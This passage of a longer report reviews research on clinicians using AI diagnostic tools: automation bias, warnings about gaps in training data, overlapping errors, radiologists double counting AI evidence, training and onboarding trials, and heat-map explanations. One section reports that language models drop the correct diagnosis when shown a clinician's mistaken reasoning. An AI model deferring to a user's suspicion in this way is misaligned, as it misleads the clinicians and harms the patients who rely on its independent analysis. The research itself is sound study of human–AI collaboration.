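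The doctors in scenario K became less confident when they read the warning. Across the whole experiment, doctors were less confident and saw the model as less reliable when they learned that similar patients were missing from the training data. Their confidence generally rose when they learned that such patients were included. The doctors had evidently understood the main point. In a clinic, a doctor who feels less sure might order another test or ask a colleague, neither of which the experiment allowed, so counting only changes of treatment could underestimate the value of disclosure.

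Staying with blue was not clearly a mistake either. The patient in scenario K would also have been ineligible for the trial, so the doctors had no evidence that fitted him well. The data were invented, so there was no true outcome to judge their choice against. Hussain and colleagues interpret the general readiness to follow the model as a sign of automation bias, but the experiment could not measure how many wrong outputs the doctors accepted.

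The third tier also combined a warning that similar patients were missing from the training data with the model's good results in an outside test. Six of the doctors who read it later worked through scenario K aloud with a researcher. Two reasoned that the gap in the data mattered less because the model still performed well. One of these two also said that the disclosure increased their confidence because the model was "being honest". A manufacturer that admits a limitation may deserve more trust in general, but the admission does not make the prediction any better for a patient unlike those in the training data.

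All six volunteers had followed the model before learning about its quality. Once they knew about the gap in the training data, they tended to favour the treatment supported by the trial, unlike most doctors in the main experiment. The researchers suspect that being observed influenced the volunteers. Explaining a decision aloud might make doctors take a warning more seriously, but six people are too few to show this.

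The fourth tier tested whether doctors understood a more technical kind of reassurance, the replication experiment. This uses ordinary medical records to assemble a group of patients who resemble those in a trial, then checks whether the model's predictions for them match the trial's results. The doctors' confidence rose when they read that the model had passed this check and fell when they read that it had failed, although the changes were statistically significant in only one of the three scenarios. When the researchers asked them to describe the check in their own words, 20 of the 32 were unsure or got it wrong, even though answers as brief as "Verifying reproducibility" were accepted.

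Doctors can benefit from a check without understanding it, as they do with blood tests, but they cannot tell when it is irrelevant unless they know what it covers. In two of the three scenarios, the patient would not have qualified for the trial, yet the doctors' confidence still rose when the model reproduced the trial's results. Reproducing those results shows that a model works for patients like those in the trial, but it is only indirect evidence that the model works for a much sicker man.

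These doctors may have found the technical material harder than others would. They rated their comfort with machine learning at 2.2 out of 5 on average, and with the statistical methods behind the replication check at 2.1. All were under 40, and 29 of the 32 were still in training. The study took place in early 2023, and only 11% of those invited took part, so the volunteers may have been unusually interested in AI. They completed the whole session in about 30 to 45 minutes, which left roughly a minute for each decision. A hospital doctor might have more time for a major choice of cancer treatment, and would usually discuss it with colleagues.

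The disclosure in the experiment was easier to use than ordinary instructions in one important respect, because the researchers told the doctors directly whether the training data included patients like the one they were treating. Instructions might state only that few people in the training data had kidney disease. A doctor would have to remember this weeks or months later, notice that it applied to her patient, and decide how much less to trust the prediction. Software could do the first two steps by checking the patient's record against the known gaps in the data and displaying a warning, but she would still have to decide how much less to trust the prediction.

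## What average performance can and cannot reveal about one case

A doctor who has understood the instructions still has to decide what to do when she and the tool disagree about a patient. If she knows only that the tool is right more often than she is, her best policy is to follow it every time, including the times it is wrong. To do better, she has to know where the tool tends to fail and have her own evidence to use instead.

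### A worked example

Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 900 of 1,000 patients, and a doctor working alone answers it correctly for 800. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning she is no more likely to be wrong when the tool is wrong than when it is right.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 720 | 80 |
| Doctor wrong | 180 | 20 |

The doctor and the tool disagree about 260 patients, and the tool is right about 180 of them (69%). With only the averages to go on, the doctor should defer to the tool whenever they disagree, which raises her correct decisions from 800 to 900. But in 80 of the 100 remaining errors, she had reached the right answer herself. She cannot tell from the averages which 80 of the 260 disagreements those are.

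Now suppose the instructions name a group, such as patients scanned on an older machine, for whom the tool is right only 60% of the time. The group contains 100 of the 1,000 patients, and the doctor is still right about 80 of them. She and the tool disagree about 44 of these patients, and the tool is wrong about 32 of the 44. If she overrides the tool in this group and follows it everywhere else, she corrects 32 errors and adds 12, so she makes 920 correct decisions instead of the 900 she would make by always following the tool. Among the other 900 patients, she still follows the tool in 48 cases where she had correctly disagreed with it.

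The warning helps because the tool is less accurate than the doctor in this group. If the tool were right about 85% of these patients, the warning would still be true, but she should keep following the tool. A trainee who is right about only 55% of them should also keep following it. The same warning should therefore lead different readers to different decisions, and the manufacturer does not know how accurate each reader is.

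The manufacturer also needs enough test cases to know that the group exists. If it tested the tool on only ten patients from the group and the tool was right about six, the tool's true accuracy for the group could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

Finally, the doctor has to recognise that a case belongs to the group before she knows the correct answer. She can see which machine produced a scan, but many known weaknesses are harder to use. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025) examined 26 breast cancers that either AI or human readers had missed. The cancers missed by AI had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those missed by people. This is encouraging for using the two to check each other, but a radiologist who knows that the tool misses small cancers still does not know which unmarked mammograms contain one.

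Breast density is more useful here because the radiologist can see it on every mammogram. A 2024 review, *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, describes a study in which AI missed seven cancers, six of them in women with dense breasts. Seven is a very small sample, and dense tissue also makes cancers harder for radiologists to see, so overriding the tool for these women might not help.

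### When the tool and the doctor make the same mistakes

In the worked example, overriding the tool throughout the named group helps because the doctor is right about 80 of these patients and the tool is right about only 60. If whatever makes the tool err also makes her err, so that she too is right about only 60, overriding it gains nothing.

Overlapping errors also limit how many of the tool's mistakes the doctor can catch among patients in general. In each row below, the tool is right for 900 patients and the doctor is right for 800, and only the number of patients they both get wrong changes.

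| Patients both get wrong | Disagreements | Tool right when they disagree | Tool errors the doctor had noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 67% | 100 |
| 20 (independent errors) | 260 | 69% | 80 |
| 60 | 180 | 78% | 40 |
| 100 | 100 | 100% | 0 |

In the last row the doctor is useless as a check on the tool, although both accuracy figures are the same as in the first row. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, therefore want hospitals to judge a tool both by its accuracy and by how much its errors overlap with those of their own clinicians.

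An AI tool and a clinician will probably get some of the same cases wrong, because some cases are hard for everyone. In the knee experiment, the AI and the unaided clinicians were wrong on the same case nearly twice as often as expected by chance. Amoei and colleagues cite *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that cancers that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI.

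A hospital could measure the overlap by recording its doctors' answers before they see the tool's, running the tool on the same cases, and counting the four combinations in the first table. But this takes many cases. In an example from Amoei and colleagues, doctors are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%, and the hospital rejects the model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. Even if the errors were independent, the model would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals are likely to have that many cases with a confirmed answer.

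Doctors cannot, in general, safely avoid the problem by following whichever prediction is more confident, their own or the tool's. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves this even when both give calibrated probabilities, so that among patients given an 80% chance of disease, 80% have it. Any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or no will, in some situations, do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless the rule practically always follows the same one.

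To see why, suppose a doctor is 95% sure of each of 400 diagnoses and is wrong about 20 of them, as she should expect. If the tool contradicts her only on those 20, she is wrong every time they disagree, even though her confidence was well calibrated. With a different tool, she might be right every time they disagree. The theorem does not show how often such cases arise, and it makes an exception for a party that is certain, because a calibrated party is never wrong when certain. A doctor could therefore safely follow the tool except when she was certain it had made an obvious mistake. Otherwise, she needs other information, such as evidence that the errors are independent or data on who tends to be right when the two disagree.

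Doctors also lose some of their independence when they see the tool's answer first. If the doctor in the worked example gave up right answers as often as the clinicians in the knee experiment did, she would still disagree with the tool on 24 of the 32 errors she could have caught in the named group. In the other eight cases she would agree with the tool, and a rule about overriding it would not help her, because the rule depends on her having reached an answer on her own. She would also adopt some of the tool's right answers, so her total score might not fall.

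Doctors can also influence a language model, because they may type in their own suspicion before asking for a diagnosis. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this with 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight models. They told the models to do their own analysis, but in one condition also showed them a clinician's reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis. On average, the models then included the correct diagnosis in their lists 5.4 percentage points less often than when they saw the case alone. The rate fell by about 30 points for GPT-4o, an older model, but barely changed for Gemini 3 Pro.

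When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 points more often, though some of them were probably just repeating it. A manufacturer that tests a model on cases alone may therefore publish an accuracy figure that does not apply when doctors share their suspicions. When doctors do share them, the model's agreement is also weaker confirmation than it appears.

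### How radiologists combine their evidence with AI predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 professional radiologists nearly ideal instructions for using an AI system. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients, with and without the AI's predictions and with and without the patient's clinical history. Beforehand, they read how researchers had developed the AI, how accurate it was for each condition, and that it used only the X-ray. They also looked at 50 example cases with the AI's predictions and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. The predictions gave them information about each case as well, in the form of a probability for each condition.

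Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. When radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but on average their estimates came no closer to the experts' judgement. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

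Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Radiologists did better with the AI when it predicted a very low probability of a condition, and worse when it predicted an intermediate one. Radiologists who were unsure without the AI also did better with it, while those who were confident that the condition was absent did worse. Someone who used all the available information correctly would not, on average, do worse with more of it.

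To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists changed their estimates. It uses log odds, the logarithm of the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The version that fitted best was:

log odds after seeing the AI = 0.88 × own log odds + 0.26 × AI evidence

The AI's evidence is the log odds of its prediction minus the log odds of the condition's usual frequency. An ideal reasoner would give this evidence and her own judgement a weight of 1 each, but would count only the part of the AI's evidence that she did not already have. The radiologists seem to have given the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, and to have treated its prediction as separate evidence although both were based on the same X-ray.

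The second mistake can push an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition affects 15% of patients, and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow puts the chance of disease at 40%. The AI analyses the same shadow and puts the chance at 30%. Since that is twice the usual frequency, it looks like further evidence of disease. Using the formula, she raises her estimate to about 47%. But she has already taken the shadow into account, so the AI's lower figure may well be a reason to lower her estimate. In the experiment, radiologists tended to raise their estimates when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, while an ideal reasoner would on average have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that ignoring the overlap pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments.

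The evidence for this double counting is stronger than the evidence that radiologists gave the AI too little weight. After the researchers corrected the radiologists' own estimates for over- and underconfidence, they found that radiologists gave nearly equal weight to their own judgement (0.64) and the AI's (0.60), but the model with double counting still fitted best. The AI's superiority also depends on the standard used to measure accuracy. The AI beat fewer than half of the radiologists when the standard was the average judgement of the other participants instead of the five experts. The researchers found no average benefit from AI assistance under either standard.

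Double counting should matter less when the tool and the doctor use different evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, show this in a mathematical model of people who completely ignore the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's. If the overlap is small, they benefit from even a weak AI. If it is moderate, a weak AI makes their decisions worse and only a strong one helps. If it is large, it is always best for either the person or the AI to decide alone. This is a theoretical result, but it suggests that a radiologist may find it harder to make good use of a tool that reads the same images she does than of one that analyses blood tests she has not seen.

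Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they estimated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. They found that it should usually be the AI alone or the radiologist alone. For one common finding, radiologists would handle about half of the cases even if missing it were extremely harmful, and they would do most of those without seeing the AI's prediction. The researchers assumed that radiologists would keep making the same mistakes. Combining the radiologists' estimates with the AI's by a statistical formula gave better results than the AI alone, so the two together contained useful information that the radiologists failed to extract.

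Some radiologists did benefit, and knowing their own reliability may have helped. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the same data using yes-or-no accuracy on 15 findings. Average accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more from AI, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation in how close the match was. This is a correlation, and it was not statistically significant with some other measures of confidence. But it fits the worked example, where the doctor has to know how often she is right as well as how often the tool is, and manufacturers can supply only the tool's accuracy.

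### Learning a tool's reliability from outcomes

Doctors might discover a tool's weaknesses by watching what happens to their patients. In the worked example, the tool would be wrong for about four in ten patients in the named group and fewer than one in ten of everyone else. A doctor could notice a difference that large, but only if she learned the outcomes and thought to count this group separately.

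In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would learn that an AI's labels were wrong if they saw every outcome immediately. Across two experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 imaginary patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug's effect was the same in both groups.

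In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
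| Experiment 1: average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: average effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians in the first experiment also rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI predicted how they treated the patients. The second experiment did not include the reliability question.

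The physicians' decisions partly explain why the labels seemed right in the first experiment. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive would have recovered, compared with about 14 of the other 30, because more of the highly sensitive group got the drug. To see that the label made no difference, the physicians had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. Each physician also saw so few patients that chance could produce a misleading pattern. But chance would have favoured the "less sensitive" group about as often, so it cannot explain the difference in average ratings across 105 people.

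In the second experiment, physicians rated a useless drug as moderately effective. This mistake is harder to excuse, because patients in both groups recovered at the same rate whether or not they were treated, and the group labelled less sensitive included plenty of untreated patients for comparison.

These experiments show that a label can outweigh evidence, but they do not show that physicians trust AI more than other sources, because none of the physicians saw labels from a human expert or worked without labels. The physicians also knew nothing about the disease or the AI's accuracy. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following a classification system may be sensible in that position, and that physicians might have paid more attention to the outcomes if the system had been described as experimental. The experiments therefore do not show whether a specific warning in the instructions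 would have helped.

Outcomes in real hospitals are usually harder to learn from. Doctors may see them months later or not at all, and whether a patient gets a follow-up test often depends on the first decision. If a radiologist accepts an AI's negative result, she may never find out that the patient had cancer.

Doctors change how they use a tool as they gain experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who read over 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs (pulmonary embolism). At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully, and it is impossible to tell which from rates of agreement alone.

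## Whether training and warnings help

Experience with a tool may make doctors more trusting without making them any better at spotting its errors, so a hospital might try to teach them instead. "Training" can mean four quite different things:

- **General AI literacy** covers how AI systems work, what they tend to get wrong and how to question their output. The literacy duty in Article 4 of the AI Act is mainly about this.
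- **Instruction on one tool** covers its accuracy and known weaknesses, such as lower accuracy on scans from an older machine.
- **Practice on failures** gives people cases where the tool is wrong and then shows them the right answer.
- **A written warning** tells them that the tool can be wrong and that they should check it.

A hospital could provide any of these without the others. In the main trials with physicians, every participant received training, while the experiments that compared different kinds of training used students or paid online participants.

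### Physicians with 20 hours of AI literacy

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences led the trial of planted errors that Sánchez reviewed. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 physicians came from several institutions in Pakistan, and all had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

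Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual sources. Half of them got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into three of the six. According to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, these errors were to be subtle but clinically significant, and a trained doctor should have been able to identify them.

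Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received which advice. They gave credit for plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or contradicted each one, and sensible next steps. Under the registered scoring plan, the choice of the most likely diagnosis earned up to 18 points and each other item at most one, so the score depended heavily on that choice.

Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the most likely diagnosis was 90.5% with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

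The loss per error was probably larger than these figures, because they average all six cases and only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so those who read the wrong advice may have lost even more.

The trial shows that physicians remain susceptible to wrong advice after a fairly long course. It does not measure the course's effect, because there was no untrained group. The protocol, *Trust or Verify*, describes only two groups, which differed in the advice they received. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points, which would mean the course helped a lot, or they might have lost the same 14. They might even have lost less, since a course on getting more out of a language model could also raise physicians'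 trust in it.

An earlier trial in Pakistan has the same gap. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes 60 physicians who had all received AI training, half of whom were then randomly given access to a language model. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%. The paper concludes that this underscores the critical need for AI education, but both groups had been trained, so the comparison provides no evidence about education. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could use it, so even after training they were not getting the full benefit of its good answers.

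Trained physicians scored 42.6% without a model in the earlier trial and 73.3% with partly wrong advice in the later one. The difference could mean that a model with serious errors in half its cases is still better than none, or just that the later cases were easier.

Medical schools have started to teach the subject too. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, followed by a practice case with a chatbot. The 185 second-year students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using the chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26, and both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did. The students apparently noticed that the AI had changed their minds but could not reliably tell whether it had improved their answers. The pilot cannot show what they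 would have done without the lecture.

The same problem affects instruction on a single tool. Clinicians in the knee experiment abandoned 24% of their right answers after wrong advice, even though they had been briefed on the system. Because all of them were briefed, the figure without a briefing is unknown.

### Explaining the bias

Skitka's report to NASA includes an experiment that did vary the instruction. In it, 144 students used the same flight simulator as in the earlier study, some alone and some in pairs. As before, all of them knew that only the automated aid could be wrong, but the training came in three versions. Some students heard that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges, and others that they must. A third group heard that they must check and also learned about automation bias, the two kinds of error it causes and how to avoid them.

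The aid gave six wrong directives. Students told only that they could check followed an average of 3.84 of them, and those told that they must check followed 3.31, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students who also learned about the errors followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either other group. So a short explanation cut commission errors by about a third compared with the basic training, but these students still followed 43% of the wrong directives.

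Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. No version of the training made a detectable difference to these omission errors, and neither did having a second person watch the screen. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), a journal article on what appears to be the same experiment, reports the same difference between the two kinds of error.

This is probably because a wrong directive gives people something to check. A student told to press a button can remember the lesson and look at the gauge, but when the aid gives no directive, nothing reminds her to look, and she has to keep watching the gauges while steering with a joystick. If this carries over to medicine, teaching radiologists about automation bias would help more with false marks than with unmarked cancers. That would be unfortunate, because the NHS readers who used AI already did better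 on the false marks and much worse on the unmarked cancers.

Skitka's team also tested something close to a written warning by showing half of the students the word "Verify" with every directive from the aid. The prompt had no detectable effect on either kind of error. It appeared with right and wrong directives alike, so it gave no clue about which ones to doubt. A line at the bottom of every AI report telling doctors to use their own judgement has the same weakness.

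More specific warnings may work better. But in one scenario in the study by Hussain and colleagues, a warning about missing training data led only three of 32 doctors to change treatment.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's results are consistent with this if "prevent" means eliminate. But an explanation takes only a few minutes, and a one-third reduction in commission errors would be well worth that time.

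Whether doctors would get the same benefit is uncertain. The students could settle any doubt by glancing at a gauge that was never wrong, whereas a radiologist who doubts a mark has to interpret the image again and may be wrong herself. But doctors have a stronger reason to check, since the students were only earning course credit.

### Practice with a tool that fails

People may take a failure they have experienced more seriously than one they have only heard about. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students, later excluding one for not following the instructions. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system while doing two smaller tasks. When something broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm, named the fault and suggested a repair.

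The researchers told every student that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid caught all ten faults for half of the students. For the other half, it missed two, and the experimenter gave feedback to make sure they noticed. All the students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the last one.

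| Failure during the test | Students who had only the warning | Students who had also practised with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| First missed fault | 80% overlooked it | 18% overlooked it |
| Second missed fault | 22% overlooked it | 18% overlooked it |
| Wrong diagnosis | About 74% followed it | About 74% followed it |

Each group had only about a dozen people, so the exact percentages mean little, but the difference at the first missed fault is too large to be due to chance. Most students who were only warned were unprepared for it, but they then learned about as much from that one real failure as the others had learned from practice.

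That second result is less encouraging for hospitals than it looks. In the simulation, a missed fault soon pushes a reading such as oxygen or pressure out of its safe range, where the operator can see it. Radiologists seldom learn that quickly that they missed a cancer, so someone would have to collect cases with known outcomes and show them the results.

Practice also made students more careful only about the kind of error they had practised with. Students who had practised with missed faults looked at the system's readings more often when the aid reported no fault, but they accepted the wrong diagnosis as often as everyone else. In an earlier experiment, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, students who had practised with wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when it reported nothing. A drill for radiologists would therefore need both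 false marks and unmarked cancers, because practice with false marks alone might teach them nothing about missed cancers, the more dangerous error.

Even thorough checking did not always work. About 80% of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped at least some of the readings they needed to test it. The other 20%, only three or four people, had looked at all the relevant readings and followed it anyway. Telling them to check more could not have helped, because they needed to understand what the readings meant or to trust their own conclusion over the aid's.

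*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in sepsis care, suggests drills of this kind, using simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice. It would combine them with an independent assessment before the clinician sees the output and a pause whenever the output conflicts with the patient's condition at the bedside. The student experiments make such drills a sensible idea, but they do not show how long the benefit would last, because Bahner's students took the test on the same day as the training.

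### Choosing which failures to show

Seeing a random selection of a tool's failures teaches people that it can be wrong, but to make better decisions they also need to learn where it tends to be wrong. A hospital can show a busy doctor only a few examples, so the examples need to be chosen well. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) developed a method for choosing them in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, and they call the training "onboarding".

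The method assumes that people start with a rough rule about when to rely on the AI. After studying an example, they apply its lesson to any new case that seems similar enough. The designers need a set of cases with known answers and an estimate of how often people get each kind of case right. They can then work out whether a person would do better to follow the AI or herself on each one. The selection works as follows:

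1. The algorithm considers every case as a possible example, along with groups of similar cases of different sizes around it.
2. For each combination, it calculates how much the person's errors would fall if she learned the lesson and applied it to the whole group.
3. It picks the combination with the largest reduction, then repeats the search for the next example, taking into account what she has already learned.

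One version of the method accepts a group of cases only if the same choice, relying on the AI or on the person, is best for all of them. Mozannar and colleagues prove that the chosen examples then achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the error reduction possible with the best set of the same size. The guarantee applies to a learner who behaves as the method assumes. Real people may judge the similarity of cases differently, or draw a different lesson from the examples.

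In the training, a person answers the example, then sees the correct answer and the AI's answer. Next she sees two more cases, one just inside the edge of the group and one just outside it, and writes a rule in her own words. For a mammography tool, a good rule might be that the AI is unreliable on images with a particular kind of implant.

Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 150 online workers in the United States, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. One group of 50 studied nine examples chosen by the algorithm. Another 50 had no training but had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, which the trained workers did not. The remaining workers studied examples chosen by an older method.

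| Average score, from 0 to 100 | Trained with the new method | Untrained, but able to see the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Questions people left to the AI | 50.7 | 57.8 |

The trained workers were better at recognising which questions to answer themselves, but they did worse on the ones they left to the AI, and overall the two groups scored almost the same. If the untrained workers could see that the AI agreed with them, they could press the button for its answer to save typing, which would raise their score on the questions they left to it. This may explain part of their advantage on those questions.

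Only 25 of the 50 trained workers wrote down the right lessons. They averaged 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other 25. Learning the lessons may have helped them, or they may just have been better at this sort of task. Even the workers who wrote down the right lessons often failed to follow them. The low success rate is discouraging because the simulated AI's errors followed such a simple pattern. It got every case of one type right and every case of another type wrong, which real AI image readers do not do.

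The team's next study, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), used a language model to describe each group of cases, such as uncongested highways at night, so participants no longer had to work out the lessons themselves. The team also recorded how people used the AI before any training, so that the algorithm could look for groups where their habits most needed correcting. Participants answered an example from each group, learned whether they and the AI were right, and then saw the description and the human and AI accuracy for that group. Afterwards they repeated any lessons they had got wrong.

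The effect of onboarding differed by task. When participants looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars, onboarding raised accuracy by 5.2% compared with no onboarding. When they answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, onboarding had no effect. Without onboarding, showing people recommendations about when to rely on the model made their results worse.

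The onboarding also included a short card about the AI, similar to a model card. For the traffic-light task, it listed an average accuracy of 78% for the AI and 72% for people. It also listed the AI's accuracy as 62% on photographs with one to four traffic lights and 86% on those with none. People could not apply these two figures directly, because their task was to find out whether there was a traffic light. The figure for photographs without cars (83%) was more usable, since people can usually see whether a photograph contains cars. A warning that a medical tool misses small cancers is also hard to use, because the clinician doesn't know beforehand whether the patient has a small cancer.

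Participants in both studies were mostly lay people recruited online, and none of the tasks was medical. Doctors know much more about their cases, so they might recognise a group of similar cases more easily, or be slower to give up their own ideas about when a tool fails. A hospital using the method would need many cases with confirmed answers, and ideally its own clinicians' unaided answers to them. It might have to repeat the work whenever the manufacturer updated the tool.

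### The cost of suspicion and the missing trial

Making people suspicious of all advice is an easy way to get them to reject more wrong advice, but they may also reject correct advice. At the rates in the knee experiment, the AI would be wrong in about 90 of 1,000 readings, and clinicians working alone would get about 69 of those right. They gave up 24% of such correct answers, or about 17. If training prevented a third of these losses, as explaining the bias did with Skitka's students, it would prevent five or six errors. But the AI would be right in the other 910 readings, and if the training also led clinicians to reject a correct result and end up wrong in just seven of those, it would do more harm than good.

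The margin is even smaller for a more accurate tool. If the tool were wrong in only ten of 1,000 readings, the same training would prevent less than one error, and a single extra mistake among the other 990 would cancel the benefit. General warnings to be sceptical of very accurate tools are therefore hard to justify unless clinicians can tell which readings to doubt. This favours teaching them to recognise a tool's particular weaknesses, where that is possible.

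To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to randomly assign clinicians to receive it or not, then give both groups the same mix of right and wrong advice. The trials in Pakistan did not do this, and neither did *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial of traffic-light cues in which all 72 physicians had AI training.

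A good study would have four groups. One would receive only the manufacturer's instructions. Each of the other three would receive the instructions plus one addition, which would be an explanation of automation bias, a lesson on the tool's known weaknesses, or a practice session with both false and missing marks. Everyone would also read the cases without AI, so that researchers could measure both over-reliance and under-reliance. A fifth group could take a course on AI literacy, though 20 hours of doctors' time would make this by far the most expensive option.

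The whole trial might need 240 clinicians, roughly as many as Agarwal and colleagues recruited for their X-ray experiment. Suppose training reduced the share of right answers lost to wrong advice from 24% to 16%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction, researchers would need about 390 cases per group in which a clinician was right alone and then saw wrong advice. If each clinician contributed ten such cases, that would take about 40 clinicians per group, or perhaps 60 because one person's answers tend to be alike. Showing that training does not lead clinicians to reject more correct advice would take many more readings, because even a small increase could cancel the benefit and would have to be ruled out.

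Researchers should also retest clinicians after several months of ordinary work, when the effect of the training may have faded. Because AI tools in routine use seldom fail, the quickest way would be to add old cases with known answers and wrong AI results to clinicians' daily lists. The clinicians would have to agree to this in advance, and it would have to be impossible to mistake the results for a current patient's.

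## Whether explanations help clinicians spot wrong outputs

Training has to prepare clinicians for errors in advance, whereas an explanation comes with the output and so might also help with errors that nobody foresaw. Health professionals want explanations and, according to the review *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, care most about those for individual results, such as which features mattered, how certain the result is and what similar cases looked like. In experiments, explanations have often raised clinicians' trust and sometimes their average accuracy, but there is little evidence that they help clinicians catch a tool's errors.

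### How tools explain their outputs

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the output. One common method, Grad-CAM, works on neural networks that turn a scan into a stack of coarse grids, each recording where one visual pattern appears. To explain a pneumonia score, Grad-CAM calculates how much the score would change if each pattern were slightly stronger, and uses the result as that pattern's weight. It then adds up the weighted patterns in every square of the grid:

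heat in a square = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + …

where a is the strength of a pattern in that square and w is its weight. The software sets negative totals to zero, enlarges the grid and lays it over the scan. Suppose two patterns have strengths of 3 and 2 in one square, and weights of 0.5 and −0.4. The heat there is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, but the doctor sees only a coloured patch and cannot tell which patterns produced it.

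A heat map can look sensible even when the AI's answer is wrong. Pneumonia and heart failure both affect the lungs, so a map that highlights the lungs fits either diagnosis. If an AI tool mistakes a harmless mole for melanoma, the map will probably cover the mole, which is where a dermatologist would look too. The map doesn't show why the AI highlighted an area, and Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023) warn in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* that users supply the reason themselves. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature in the highlighted area will assume that the AI relied on it, although the AI may have relied on a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in the same area.

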